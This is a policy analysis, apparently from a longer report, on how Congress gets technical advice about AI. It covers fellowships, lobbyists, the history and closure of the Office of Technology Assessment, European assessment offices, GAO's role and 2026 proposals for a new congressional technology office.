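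Companies have paid for fellows too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia substantially supported the AAAS's AI cohort when it began. AAAS lists itself, the Moore Foundation and scientific societies among its sponsors for 2025–26. Fellows with opposite leanings might balance each other across Congress, but they probably don't within a single office, which may have only one person who understands the subject.

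TechCongress has the strictest rules of the three programs. It takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, limits each funder to a quarter of its budget, and places equal numbers of fellows with each party. Its fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest. These rules make it harder for a funder to buy influence, though they can't remove the opinions fellows bring. Offices have their own safeguards. One supervisor told Shorr that the office kept fellows off politically charged topics. Another thought this was unnecessary because fellows had better political judgment than people gave them credit for.

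Congress could settle most of the dispute by paying for the experts itself. At the FAS rate of $154,000, hiring one for each of the 535 members would cost about $82 million a year before benefits and office space. That is a little over 1 percent of the roughly $7 billion Congress spends each year on the legislative branch. Recruiting that many good people would be harder than finding the money, and many offices might prefer to hire more communications staff.

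### Lobbyists as a substitute

Offices without experts have to get their information elsewhere. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. The aides included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. TechCongress had placed nine AI fellows that year, fewer than the number of aides on the trip.

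The aides may well have learned a lot, since people who make chips and run data centers know things that nobody in Congress does. TechCongress also takes its fellows to technology companies during orientation, along with universities and civil society groups. But a company has no reason to volunteer facts that hurt its case, and an aide without technical knowledge won't know which questions would reveal them. Fellows have an interest in pleasing possible future employers, and about a third of TechCongress fellows return to industry in jobs that involve policy. While they are in Congress, though, they work for the member, who can ask them what the lobbyist left out.

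Lobbyists also answer questions faster than academics, according to Ashtari and colleagues' interviewees, who said that a single hearing could cover 25 to 30 bills. Under that pressure, staff relied more on lobbyists and party leaders to tell them how to vote. A moratorium on AI could give an aide time to wait for a professor's answer, but it wouldn't delay the other bills, and the aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too.

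One research staff member in California had a social science degree and no scientific training. This person said staff didn't use research "if we can't really digest it, so lobbyists are really helpful". Another interviewee remembered an earlier budget crisis, when the legislature cut its staff sharply and closed the Assembly Office of Research. The state set up the California Research Bureau to replace some of the lost analysis, but the interviewee said the "people who were subject matter experts were the lobbyists now."

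## How technology assessment offices work and how long they take

A legislature can set up its own office to study technology so that it doesn't have to rely mainly on lobbyists for expertise. The office's staff can spend more than a year on one question, bring together people who disagree about it, and lay out legislators' options. The best-known example is Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a model for several European parliaments. A full OTA assessment typically took about 18 months, and the office needed most of a decade to win the trust of both parties.

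### An assessment, step by step

Under the 1972 law that created the OTA, only a committee chair could request a study, though the office's board, or its director after consulting the board, could also start one. According to the office's own account, *The Assessment Process*, the chair and the committee's senior minority member usually made the request together, often with the support of another committee. OTA staff then considered whether they had the people for the job, whether they could tell the committee anything useful, and whether both parties wanted the answer.

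Peter Blair, then an assistant director, described the next steps in a 1994 talk in the office's archive, *The OTA Legacy*. Committees asked for far more studies than the office could do, so its directors negotiated over priorities and worked hard to define each study's scope. They then took a proposal to the board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, which met about every six weeks.

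The board decided whether a study should go ahead and, at the end, whether the staff had followed the process. Blair recalled a member who voted to release a report on the textile industry and issued a press release the next day attacking some of its policy options. Blair thought the member had done both of his jobs, though some people thought him hypocritical. Blair's view seems right, because a board that released only the reports its members agreed with would have been useless to people who disagreed with them.

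Once the board approved a study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome, deliberately choosing people who disagreed. The panel met two or three times. For a 1976 study of medical technology, the OTA's list of the panel's duties included suggesting sources, checking drafts for accuracy and arguing for and against particular options. The panel did not decide the report's conclusions. Blair explained that the office didn't seek consensus because Congress would probably not have asked for the study if one had been available.

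A small team under a project director did the research, hired contractors for the larger pieces of analysis, visited sites and held workshops. About 40 percent of the research staff were temporary, recruited for a particular assessment, so the office could hire a specialist in nuclear waste without keeping one on the permanent staff. As many as a hundred outsiders then reviewed the draft. After the board gave final approval, the office sent the report to the committee that had asked for it and a summary to every member of Congress.

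The office reported nearly 5,000 outside panelists and workshop participants a year, but Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on its board, said there were several hundred in a normal year and up to 1,500 in some. Even several hundred is far more than the 21 people who testified at the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's six AI hearings.

OTA's finished reports set out policy options and their likely consequences but seldom recommended an option. This frustrated George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, who told reporters in the 1980s that Congress needed clearer advice. But the format made the reports hard to dismiss. Houghton noted that both sides had cited OTA reports in the debates over the North American Free Trade Agreement and Oregon's Medicaid program, although each side may have quoted only the pages it liked. The format would suit AI questions that depend on values, such as which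 definition of a fair risk score a state should adopt.

### Time, staff and money

An OTA assessment took one to two years by the office's own account, 18 to 24 months according to Blair, and 18 months on average according to Graves and Schuman. These figures probably exclude the negotiations before approval. The board approved the study behind *Identifying Health Technologies That Work* in August 1992. Work began on 1 October and the report came out at least 15 months later, in 1994, with five background papers still to follow.

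In the OTA's last decade, Congress limited it to 143 permanent staff, and temporary staff brought the total to about 200. Well over half of the researchers had doctorates. Blair put the direct cost of an assessment at about $500,000, excluding salaries and other overheads, which he called substantial. Congress gave the office $21.3 million for 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Dividing that by the roughly 20 projects the office started in a typical year gives a little over $1 million each. This overstates a full assessment's share of the budget, since the money also paid for shorter papers, briefings and testimony.

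Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) complained more about its delays than its cost. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Supporters replied that OTA staff gave committees plenty of help before reports were finished, and that in the office's busiest period they testified more than once a week. Some of OTA's most praised early work was also quick. Colin Norman reported in *Technology Review* in 1977 that its short analyses of President Ford's and President Carter's energy plans had helped win more money for energy conservation.

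The quick work depended on staff who already knew the subject. Experienced analysts can give a committee a useful answer about a bill in weeks, but their knowledge often comes from an earlier study that took two years.

A report on AI goes out of date faster than reports on most of the OTA's subjects did. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, as METR estimated, it grows about sixfold during an 18-month assessment. Data from the first month would describe systems much weaker than those on sale when the report came out.

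The OTA's record suggests that the rest of a report can last much longer. The office published a study of tanker safety and oil spills in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Tankers had changed by then, but the basic ways of preventing spills and the reasons companies neglected them had apparently changed less. A study of AI could separate what the models can do, which staff would have to update constantly, from questions that change more slowly, such as who should be liable when a model causes harm.

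### A study that influenced a law

Houghton said the OTA contributed to the debates over the 1980 Energy Security Act, the Superfund law on toxic waste sites and the Clean Air Act. He also said that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. These claims are plausible, but he did not identify any provision that would have been different without the office. The OTA's influence is easier to trace in the case of lie detectors.

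In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to make wider use of polygraph tests on federal employees, partly to find out who was leaking secrets. Jack Brooks, chair of the House Government Operations Committee, asked the OTA to review the research. Its staff published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* that November. They found some evidence that the tests worked in investigations of specific crimes, but in field studies examiners wrongly judged an average of about 19 percent of innocent people to be lying. They found hardly any research on whether the tests could screen job applicants.

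In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. It still let them test an employee they reasonably suspected in a specific theft or similar loss, under strict conditions. The OTA's review had made much the same distinction between investigating an incident and screening people in general, and supporters of the bill cited the review.

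The review was only one reason for the law. Labor unions and civil liberties groups wanted to restrict the tests anyway, and many states had already done so. Congress also exempted government employers, so the law did not cover the federal employees Brooks had asked about. The OTA could tell members that the evidence for screening was weak, but it could not make them apply that finding to the government.

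The staff finished the review in less than a year, and the law followed four and a half years later. The staff were quick because the question was narrow and other researchers had already done the experiments, so a full assessment wasn't needed. Some AI questions are about as narrow, such as whether any test before release could show that a model poses an imminent risk. But the staff would have far fewer experiments to review, and a legislature might have to pay for new ones.

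### From a law to a trusted office

Congress took nearly a decade to create the OTA. A House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, began hearings on scientific advice for Congress in October 1963, and Daddario introduced a bill in 1970. Opponents in industry mocked technology assessment as "technology arrestment". Members of Congress worried more about who would control the office. Brooks objected that the president would effectively choose most of the board, and his amendment led to a board made up entirely of members of Congress. The House passed the bill 256 to 118 in February 1972, and President Nixon signed it in October.

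*New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle 1995) reports that the office had trouble finding somewhere to work and did not start in earnest until early 1974, more than a year after the law creating it was signed. Congress gave it $2 million for its first year, and it had 42 staff. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair, proposed a study of generic drugs because drug companies and government experts had given his subcommittee contradictory testimony. The office's council of outside advisers was supposed to comment first but was not due to meet for another month. The board refused to wait, and the report came out in July 1974 (Kunkle 1995).

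The office's first report came 21 months after Nixon signed the law creating it. The report was fairly small and covered a single question that a senator already wanted answered. A legislature that created a similar office at the start of a two-year moratorium, and moved at the same speed, would get its first report with three months left.

Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which draws on the OTA's archives, reports that by 1977 the founding director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Kennedy of taking over the office, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Congress had cut the OTA's budget. Board members also had their own aides working inside the office.

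The archive supports most of this, with some qualifications. Norman reported that Daddario, the first director, had always planned to stay only until the office was running. The vice chair, Marjorie Holt of Maryland, left after losing three disputes with Kennedy, including one over whether the office should study the data behind a proposed ban on the sweetener saccharin. She thought Kennedy wanted only a study that would support his position. Most of the senators on the board, not just Kennedy, had aides in the office.

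Goldman's point about the budget is a little misleading. Congress gave the OTA $1.6 million less than it had asked for, but CRS found that the office's funding grew steadily throughout its existence. The same spending law limited the staff to 130, when the office had recently employed 151. Norman raised a more serious problem after the office had published more than 40 reports, which was that it could claim decisive influence on few issues.

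Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, stayed about a year. He won control over hiring, which removed the board's aides from the office. But he also wanted the OTA to choose its own long-term subjects, and committees resented it when he neglected their immediate problems. John Gibbons, a physicist, took over in 1979. According to Kunkle, many insiders saw his appointment as the office's last chance. Gibbons kept Peterson's control over staff, ended cost overruns and began asking committees every year what they needed.

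The main test of the office's independence came in 1984. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, wrote an OTA paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three experts review it, and he refused the request after they advised against withdrawal. The conservative Heritage Foundation complained that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defense, although it praised the office's quality control the same year.

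In 1988, 14 years after the OTA opened, an Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player", which Goldman cites as evidence that the office had won trust. But the article also quoted Senator Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican who was vice chair of the OTA's board, criticizing the office for straying into social policy. That same year, Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina called its reports largely "useless or irrelevant". Goldman estimates that the office took most of a decade to win trust, which seems about right if trust means that most members of both parties accepted its work, though some conservatives never did.

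A new office could probably move faster, because its founders would know from the start to keep members' aides out and let the director do the hiring. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives, including Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, put forward a bill to create such an office, the Congressional Office of Technology, as Beyer's office announced in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). But Graves and Schuman point out that a successor to the OTA would start without its network of experts or its established habits, in a more polarized Congress. The founders could copy the OTA's rules quickly, but members would still want to see how the office behaved when a report displeased one of the parties.

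### Three conditions for useful advice

Goldman judges the OTA by a test that David Cash, William Clark and colleagues developed at Harvard. They argued that scientific advice shapes decisions only if it is salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it answers a question decision-makers have, in time for them to use the answer. It is credible if they believe the evidence and reasoning are sound. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair, meaning that people with something at stake were heard and nobody rigged the result.

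Advice can be salient, credible or legitimate without being all three. A lobbyist's memo that arrives the night before a vote is salient and may be accurate, but the other side won't regard it as legitimate. An academic paper on how neural networks learn may be credible but no help with a liability bill.

Cash and his colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality usually weaken the others. At the OTA, for example, a panel of people who disagreed made reports more legitimate and a hundred reviewers made them more credible, but both took time and made the reports less salient. Fred Wood, a former OTA staff member, accepted that public participation could take a lot of time and still leave some groups dissatisfied. Early critics of the office said it produced too many short analyses, while later critics said it concentrated on long studies and neglected what committees needed.

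Goldman concludes that the OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, because too few members used it. This seems too harsh on its work for committees, which asked for more studies than it could do. In 1984 Frank Press, head of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that the office had become "too popular with Congress" to spend enough time on long-term questions. But Goldman is right about members who didn't chair a committee. They could not request a study, so most had little reason to defend the office. Its legitimacy was also probably less secure than she suggests, given the accusations of bias from Helms and others.

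This test provides a good argument for a moratorium. The OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had decided, and a moratorium would postpone the decision until the report was ready. Congress could then get a thorough assessment on time without giving up review or a balanced panel. For this to work, lawmakers would have to commission the study at the start and leave the question open until it was finished. Bernie Sanders's data-center bill does not leave the question open, because it lists required laws. Under a state-law moratorium, the technology would keep changing while the staff worked.

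A moratorium could also make a study less legitimate. Legislators who voted against the moratorium might see the study as part of the campaign for it, and an office without a track record would struggle to convince them otherwise.

### Offices in Europe

European parliaments have balanced speed and depth in different ways. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) opened in 1989 with money from outside Parliament. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages. A staff member or visiting doctoral student reads the research and interviews experts, and outside specialists check the draft. Many of the students stay for about three months, so a note takes months, while an OTA report took one or two years.

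Members of Parliament can read four pages on the way to a debate, so the notes should do well on salience. But they are too short to compare policy options in much detail, and they summarize existing research without adding to it. It is hard to tell how much members use the notes, because reading one leaves no record. A count of downloads would have the same weakness as a count of briefing attendees.

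The Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, set up the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) in 1990 for a three-year trial and then made it permanent. An outside research institute, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs TAB under contract, and members from the different parliamentary groups choose its subjects together. Its full studies are in-depth and often take about two years, much like the OTA's. The Bundestag publishes them as parliamentary papers. Publication shows that a study reached the committee that asked for it, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

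The European Parliament started its panel, known as STOA, in 1987 and relies mainly on contractors. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European technology assessment offices, the panel signed contracts in 2014 with groups of experts in many fields, and these ran until 2018. This saves time because the parliament has already chosen its experts when a question comes up. The panel also arranges for experts to brief committees when a project produces important interim results or a subject is in the news, so members don't have to wait for the final report. An American legislature could arrange such contracts and briefings before enacting a moratorium.

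Spain's lower house set up a much newer office, Oficina C, with the national science foundation in 2021, and the office published its first reports in 2022. The founders of a new office can therefore still expect to wait about as long for first results as the OTA's founders did. One of those reports, on AI in health care, came out before the chatbots that patients and doctors soon began to use, so legislators who relied on it a year later would have missed much of what had changed. Its material on medical data and the testing of diagnostic software would have stayed useful for longer.

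POST has taken on narrower questions. In January 2025 it published notes on AI in mental health care, one on delivering services and another on ethics and regulation. Any description in them of what a chatbot can do is almost certainly out of date because of newer models, but legislators still have to decide when a chatbot that offers therapy counts as a medical device.

TAB produced the fastest response to a new AI system. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and in April 2023 the office published a paper explaining how such systems work and what effects they might have. The paper was already out of date on capabilities because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, the month before, but a member who read it would still have understood why these systems make things up. TAB had worked for the Bundestag for more than 30 years by then and did not have to hire staff or persuade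 a board before starting.

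## Why the Office of Technology Assessment closed and what replaced it

Congress took nearly a decade to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed at the end of September 1995, less than a year after Republicans won both chambers in November 1994. The OTA's closure is the best available guide to how easily Congress could discard what it learned about AI during a moratorium.

### How Congress closed the office

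Congress closed the OTA by ending its funding, without repealing the 1972 law that created it. The office received $21.3 million for 1995 and $3.6 million for 1996 to shut down. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes that the law's provisions for a director, a board and a council of advisers remain in force, so Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board.

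The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* put the number of people who lost their jobs at 200, while other accounts give the office's size as 143. Both figures are defensible. Congress capped the OTA's "staff employees" at 143 from 1985, and the office reported exactly that number through 1991. It then reported 193, and 210 a year later. CRS suspects that the office had started counting contractors, so it probably had about 143 people on staff and another 50 or so on contract.

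Amo Houghton, the New York Republican on the OTA's board, tried to save most of the office by moving it into CRS with about 140 of its 190 jobs and a budget of $15 million. CRS's history states that his amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report from the time that says the House adopted it. The committee's report is better evidence because the senators were explaining why they rejected the House's plan, which they thought would "substantially harm" CRS.

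The staff rushed to finish what they could. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reports that they expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so. They cut some short and photocopied others because there was no time to print them. They had to abandon several large studies, including one on protecting the country from terrorists or small states with weapons of mass destruction.

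### Why Congress chose this office

The new majority had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at the OTA, wrote a week after the vote that the small office "got lost in the dust of the political stampede", according to Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*. The cuts went beyond the OTA. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) had kept at least 5,300 staff for 20 years and was down to 3,500. But GAO lost about a third of its staff, while the OTA lost everyone. Houghton's plan would also have saved about a third of the OTA's budget, so budget cutting explains why the office was in danger better than it explains why Congress rejected his plan.

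Many Republicans also believed that the OTA was biased, most of all because of a dispute over missile defense. When Ashton Carter's 1984 paper for the office cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield, the Heritage Foundation accused the OTA of disclosing highly sensitive information. It also said that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis. Heritage cited experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and in the missile-defense program itself who disputed the paper's accuracy. Four years later, Senator Jesse Helms called the OTA "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong. The journalist Donald Lambro had already accused the office, in a 1980 book, of always agreeing with Senator Edward Kennedy.

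Carter's main conclusion has held up well. The United States never built a shield like the one Reagan described, and Rush Holt, the physicist who later tried to revive the OTA, said its staff had called the technology unworkable because it didn't work. Being right about missile defense doesn't prove the office was neutral in general. Richard Sclove, who wrote a Wilson Center report on technology assessment, thought the OTA sometimes implied that policy analysis can be objective, and so hid the value judgments in how it framed a study.

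It is harder to tell how much the grievance mattered in 1995. Duffany, whose article favors reviving the OTA, quotes two journalists who wrote that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, "particularly despised" the office. Morgan told him that the high-profile missile work was part of the trouble. But the OTA's budget grew faster than inflation for eight years after Carter's paper, and Republicans controlled the Senate for the first few of those years. Henry Hyde and Charles Grassley, both conservative Republicans, defended the office. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the cut in the House, praised its "good, solid professionals". He may have meant it, or he may have found it easier to win votes by talking about waste than by accusing scientists of bias.

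Packard told the House that the OTA was redundant because CRS and GAO both had scientific staff who could do the same work. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had reported hearing this complaint from colleagues in 1979, so it wasn't purely partisan. But Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the Los Angeles Times that for most of the OTA's high-technology reports "we obviously don't have the expertise". Grassley told the Senate that 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58 percent at the OTA. He added that GAO had relied on the OTA for the technical parts of its studies.

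The remaining explanation is that too few members had ever used the OTA. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists thinks this is why it closed, and Leary reported the same theory at the time. John Gibbons, the former director, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Apart from the office's own board and director, only committee chairs could start a study. Democrats had controlled the House for the OTA's entire existence, so no House Republican had ever requested a study as a chair. When Republicans took over the House committees in January 1995, most of the new chairs had done no more than join someone else's request. The House didn't fill its seats on the OTA's board that year.

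This explanation seems the most persuasive for why the OTA in particular closed. Republicans also proposed abolishing the Commerce Department, but it was much larger, had beneficiaries in every state, and survived. The budget drive put many agencies at risk, and the OTA had few supporters in the new majority. Suspicion over missile defense probably made some leaders happy to see it close, while the duplication argument reassured members who had no strong view.

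A new AI office could have the same problem. Members who create one during a moratorium might not chair any committee a few years later, and their successors will judge it by whether it has been useful to them.

### What Congress lost

The clearest loss is the OTA's reports, about 750 publications that included full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. GAO didn't publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, so for seven years after the OTA closed, Congress had no support office doing this kind of work. Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, writes in *After the Fall* (2013) that congressional leaders had assumed CRS would take over the OTA's mission, but it never did.

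The Congressional Research Service (CRS) wasn't set up to do OTA's work. Most of its analysis takes hours, days or weeks, and only some of its longer reports take months. In 1999 it broke up much of its science staff and moved the analysts into units on subjects such as energy and health. Blair thinks this diluted its coverage of science policy, while CRS managers thought it improved their advice. They could both be right, because a specialist who sits with energy analysts may give better advice on an energy bill, while nobody is left to study a new technology that doesn't belong to any existing subject.

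Congress briefly turned to the National Academies, private nonprofits it chartered to advise the government on science. It requested or required 59 of their reports in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a typical two-year Congress. By 2001 and 2002 the number was back to normal. Academies reports usually recommend a course of action that a committee of experts has agreed on, but Jon Peha, an engineering professor, has argued that members of Congress often want to see the options and choose for themselves.

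The reports also take a long time. In 2006, Blair told a House committee that an Academies study took 18 months on average, after six to nine months to arrange a contract through a federal agency. At that pace of 24 to 27 months, a study that Congress ordered on the first day of a two-year moratorium might not arrive before the moratorium ended.

Requests may have fallen because members found that the substitutes didn't meet their needs, or because they hadn't wanted the information very much. Those who closed the OTA could fairly argue for the second explanation. If Congress had badly missed the OTA's assessments, it could have ordered more from the Academies or restored the office, and for years it did neither.

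It is much harder to show that the closure made members less informed or laws worse. The best evidence is Ban and colleagues' finding that the two committees that had relied most on the OTA invited fewer researchers to testify afterward, but this doesn't measure what members knew or how good the laws were. Committees were also losing staff, and the number of hearings fell by 63 percent between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16, so the closure was only one of several losses of capacity. European parliaments that set up offices around the same time differ from Congress in too many other ways for a useful comparison.

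Most claims about the damage are therefore anecdotes. In Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, says that reading the OTA's report on missile defense "could have saved taxpayers $25 billion". His example undercuts his point, because the OTA was open when it published that analysis and Congress kept funding the program for years anyway. The same article suggests that lawmakers might have paid more attention to climate change if the OTA had survived, though it adds that we'll never know. But the OTA did study climate change before it closed, and members of Congress disagreed about the issue mostly over costs and the role of government.

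The most likely loss is that, after 1995, committees had fewer people to ask whether a witness's technical claim was true. That probably affected the details of bills more than how members voted, and such details are hard to trace 30 years later.

### GAO as a replacement

GAO slowly became the main substitute. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies, and GAO chose biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It held two meetings with 35 outside experts, arranged through the National Academies, and published its report about a year after the money became available, five months later than Congress had wanted.

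For most of the next two decades the work stayed small. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a center for technology assessment. That year Senate appropriators said that GAO should assess only subjects that the leaders of both chambers supported. Congress provided $2.5 million for the work in 2008. From 2002 to April 2020 GAO published 16 assessments, slightly less than one a year.

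The pace picked up in 2019, when GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at Congress's urging. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to between 100 and 140. GAO published close to 40 assessments between 2019 and September 2025, about six a year. It also added two-page explainers, called Spotlights, and a yearly report on emerging technologies. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Duffany that the team could meet "almost any congressional S&T need".

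GAO's work on AI predates the debate over a moratorium. Its first broad assessment appeared in March 2018, eight months after the expert forum on which it was based. In April 2025 GAO assessed the environmental and human effects of generative AI and found that companies disclosed too little about their energy and water use for anyone to estimate the effects well. That finding is useful to Congress, and the quarterly reports in Bernie Sanders's data-center bill would partly fix the problem. GAO's September 2025 Spotlight on AI agents was two pages long, short enough for an aide to read before a meeting but too short to compare several ways of regulating agents.

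Critics have questioned whether an audit agency should do technology assessments. Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice in 2019, said that GAO is designed to look backward. Auditors examine whether a program worked, while technology assessors have to consider what might happen under policies that nobody has tried. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, found that GAO's reports offered fewer policy options than the OTA's had, but thought that Congress could fix this with direction and money. Blair objects that GAO has no equivalent of the OTA's board, on which members of both parties chose the subjects, and that its much larger auditing business weakens its connection to what Congress is working on.

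GAO is also vulnerable to the budget process that ended the OTA. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by about half. Gene Dodaro, its head at the time, warned that he would have to reduce staff by 63 percent and "curtail investment in our science and technology capabilities". Congress did not make a cut that large. Still, the warning suggests that technology assessment would be among the first things cut, because the law requires much of GAO's other work, while its instructions to do assessments have mostly come in reports accompanying annual spending bills.

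These weaknesses matter less for a short moratorium than for the long run. GAO already has staff, a process and several completed AI reports, so it could start an assessment within weeks of a request. If a new study took about as long as the biometrics trial, it would be finished halfway through a two-year halt. The constraint would be the number of studies, because the team produces only about six a year across all of science and technology. A moratorium that raised a dozen technical questions would take up its entire output for two years.

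### Attempts to bring the office back

Members of Congress began trying to restore the OTA almost immediately, and Holt repeatedly offered amendments to fund it. The most successful attempt came in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for the office. The final spending law did not fund it, and Physics Today reports that negotiators instead gave GAO an extra $40 million, partly for science staff.

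A study that Congress had ordered helped defeat the idea of reviving the OTA. In it, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management, recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving the OTA. McCord, a member of its panel, explained that Congress had declined to do so for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether a new office could last. His worry was reasonable, but the argument is somewhat circular, since members then cited the study as a reason to decline again. Congress didn't create the science adviser's office either.

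Members of Congress led by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, have also introduced bills to update the OTA's founding law and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. In Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*, Takano said he wanted to "shed the baggage of the past". The 2019 bill had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). The next version had 31 cosponsors and the one after that had 11, all of them Democrats. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored the bill in the Senate in 2019 and again in the Congress of 2023–24, but his staff said in 2025 that he didn't plan to sponsor it a third time.

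The number of House cosponsors therefore fell while AI was becoming one of the most discussed subjects in Washington. This doesn't prove that support was collapsing, because cosponsor counts partly reflect how hard a sponsor's staff work to collect names, but it suggests that more concern about AI doesn't automatically produce more demand for an office to study it. In 2025, 34 House Democrats signed a letter requesting $6 million for the OTA but didn't receive it.

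Congress has reversed a similar decision before. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how federal agencies make rules and decisions. It restored the agency in 2009 with $1.5 million, and by 2019 the budget was $3.1 million. As with the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress had never repealed the founding law, so it only needed to appropriate the money.

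### The Congressional Office of Technology bill

Takano introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026 with fellow Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Foster and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. Obernolte's support is especially important because he is the first Republican sponsor in the House since Stefanik, chaired the House AI task force and co-wrote the 2026 draft on state AI laws. In the announcement from Beyer's office, Casten explained the need for the bill by saying that he could judge energy technologies but couldn't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity.

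In *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, Will (2026) reports that the proposed office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work.

The previous version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), would have let any member request an assessment without depending on committee chairs. A board appointed jointly by the leaders of both parties would have reviewed these requests, and the office would have tried to take on equal numbers of requests from each party. Staff could have briefed members and helped draft bills without going through the board. The office would have had to publish its finished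 reports and report each year how many requests it received, so appropriators could track demand.

These changes address most of the reasons the OTA was easy to close. An ordinary member who gets a useful answer in two weeks has a reason to defend the office, whichever party is in charge. Splitting requests equally between the parties would make it harder to accuse the office of working for the majority, though it could force staff to choose a weaker question from one party over a better one from the other.

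Quick answers and long studies would compete for the same people. The 2026 bill specifies no funding, and Will notes that the most recent request was for $6 million. After inflation, that is less than a fifth of the OTA's 1995 budget and less than the OTA got in its first year. At the OTA's cost per person, $6 million in 2019 would have paid for about 36 people. If each of the 541 members and delegates asked one question a year and each answer took one person a week, the questions would occupy about a third of the staff. A two-week answer can be good only if someone in the office already knows the subject, and experts on one-year loans would take their knowledge with them when they left, as congressional fellows do.

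Takano introduced the bill about two months before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the sponsors will have to start again. The new Democratic majority may be friendlier to the bill, since nearly all its sponsors have been Democrats. But an office created mostly by Democrats would begin with the partisan reputation that hurt the OTA, so support from Republicans like Obernolte may matter as much as having enough votes.

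The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes an alternative to the bill, an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor much like the one the 2019 study recommended. The office would be a central hub for the scientific resources that Congress already has, so it would probably be cheaper and quicker to set up, but it would depend on GAO and CRS for most of the analysis.

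### The case against a new office

GAO's growth is the simplest argument against creating a new office. Its team already publishes assessments, while a new office would first have to hire staff, find space and establish a reputation. Someone who cares mainly about the next two years should probably prefer giving GAO more money. Supporters of a new office can answer that GAO still has no board to protect its choice of subjects, and that Congress could cut its technology team without closing anything.

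Some conservatives object to technology assessment itself. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* described a belief among Republicans that the OTA had supplied a scientific justification for liberal policies. In 1970, before the office existed, an academic told a House hearing that predicting a technology's effects was "conceptually impossible" and that Congress should leave the job to the market. The point about prediction is stronger for AI, since many confident forecasts about it have been wrong within a few years. But members of Congress have to make predictions even if they don't study the subject, because a vote for or against a moratorium depends on a forecast of what AI companies would do without one.

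A more serious objection is that Congress already has more advice than it can use. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and found that the main problem was the gap between the advice it receives and what it can absorb. Members' offices have few people who can read a technical report and turn it into an amendment. If that is right, the $6 million would be better spent on committee staff. At the $154,000 that the Federation of American Scientists offered a congressional fellow, it would pay for about 39 specialists, who would be in the room when members negotiated the text.

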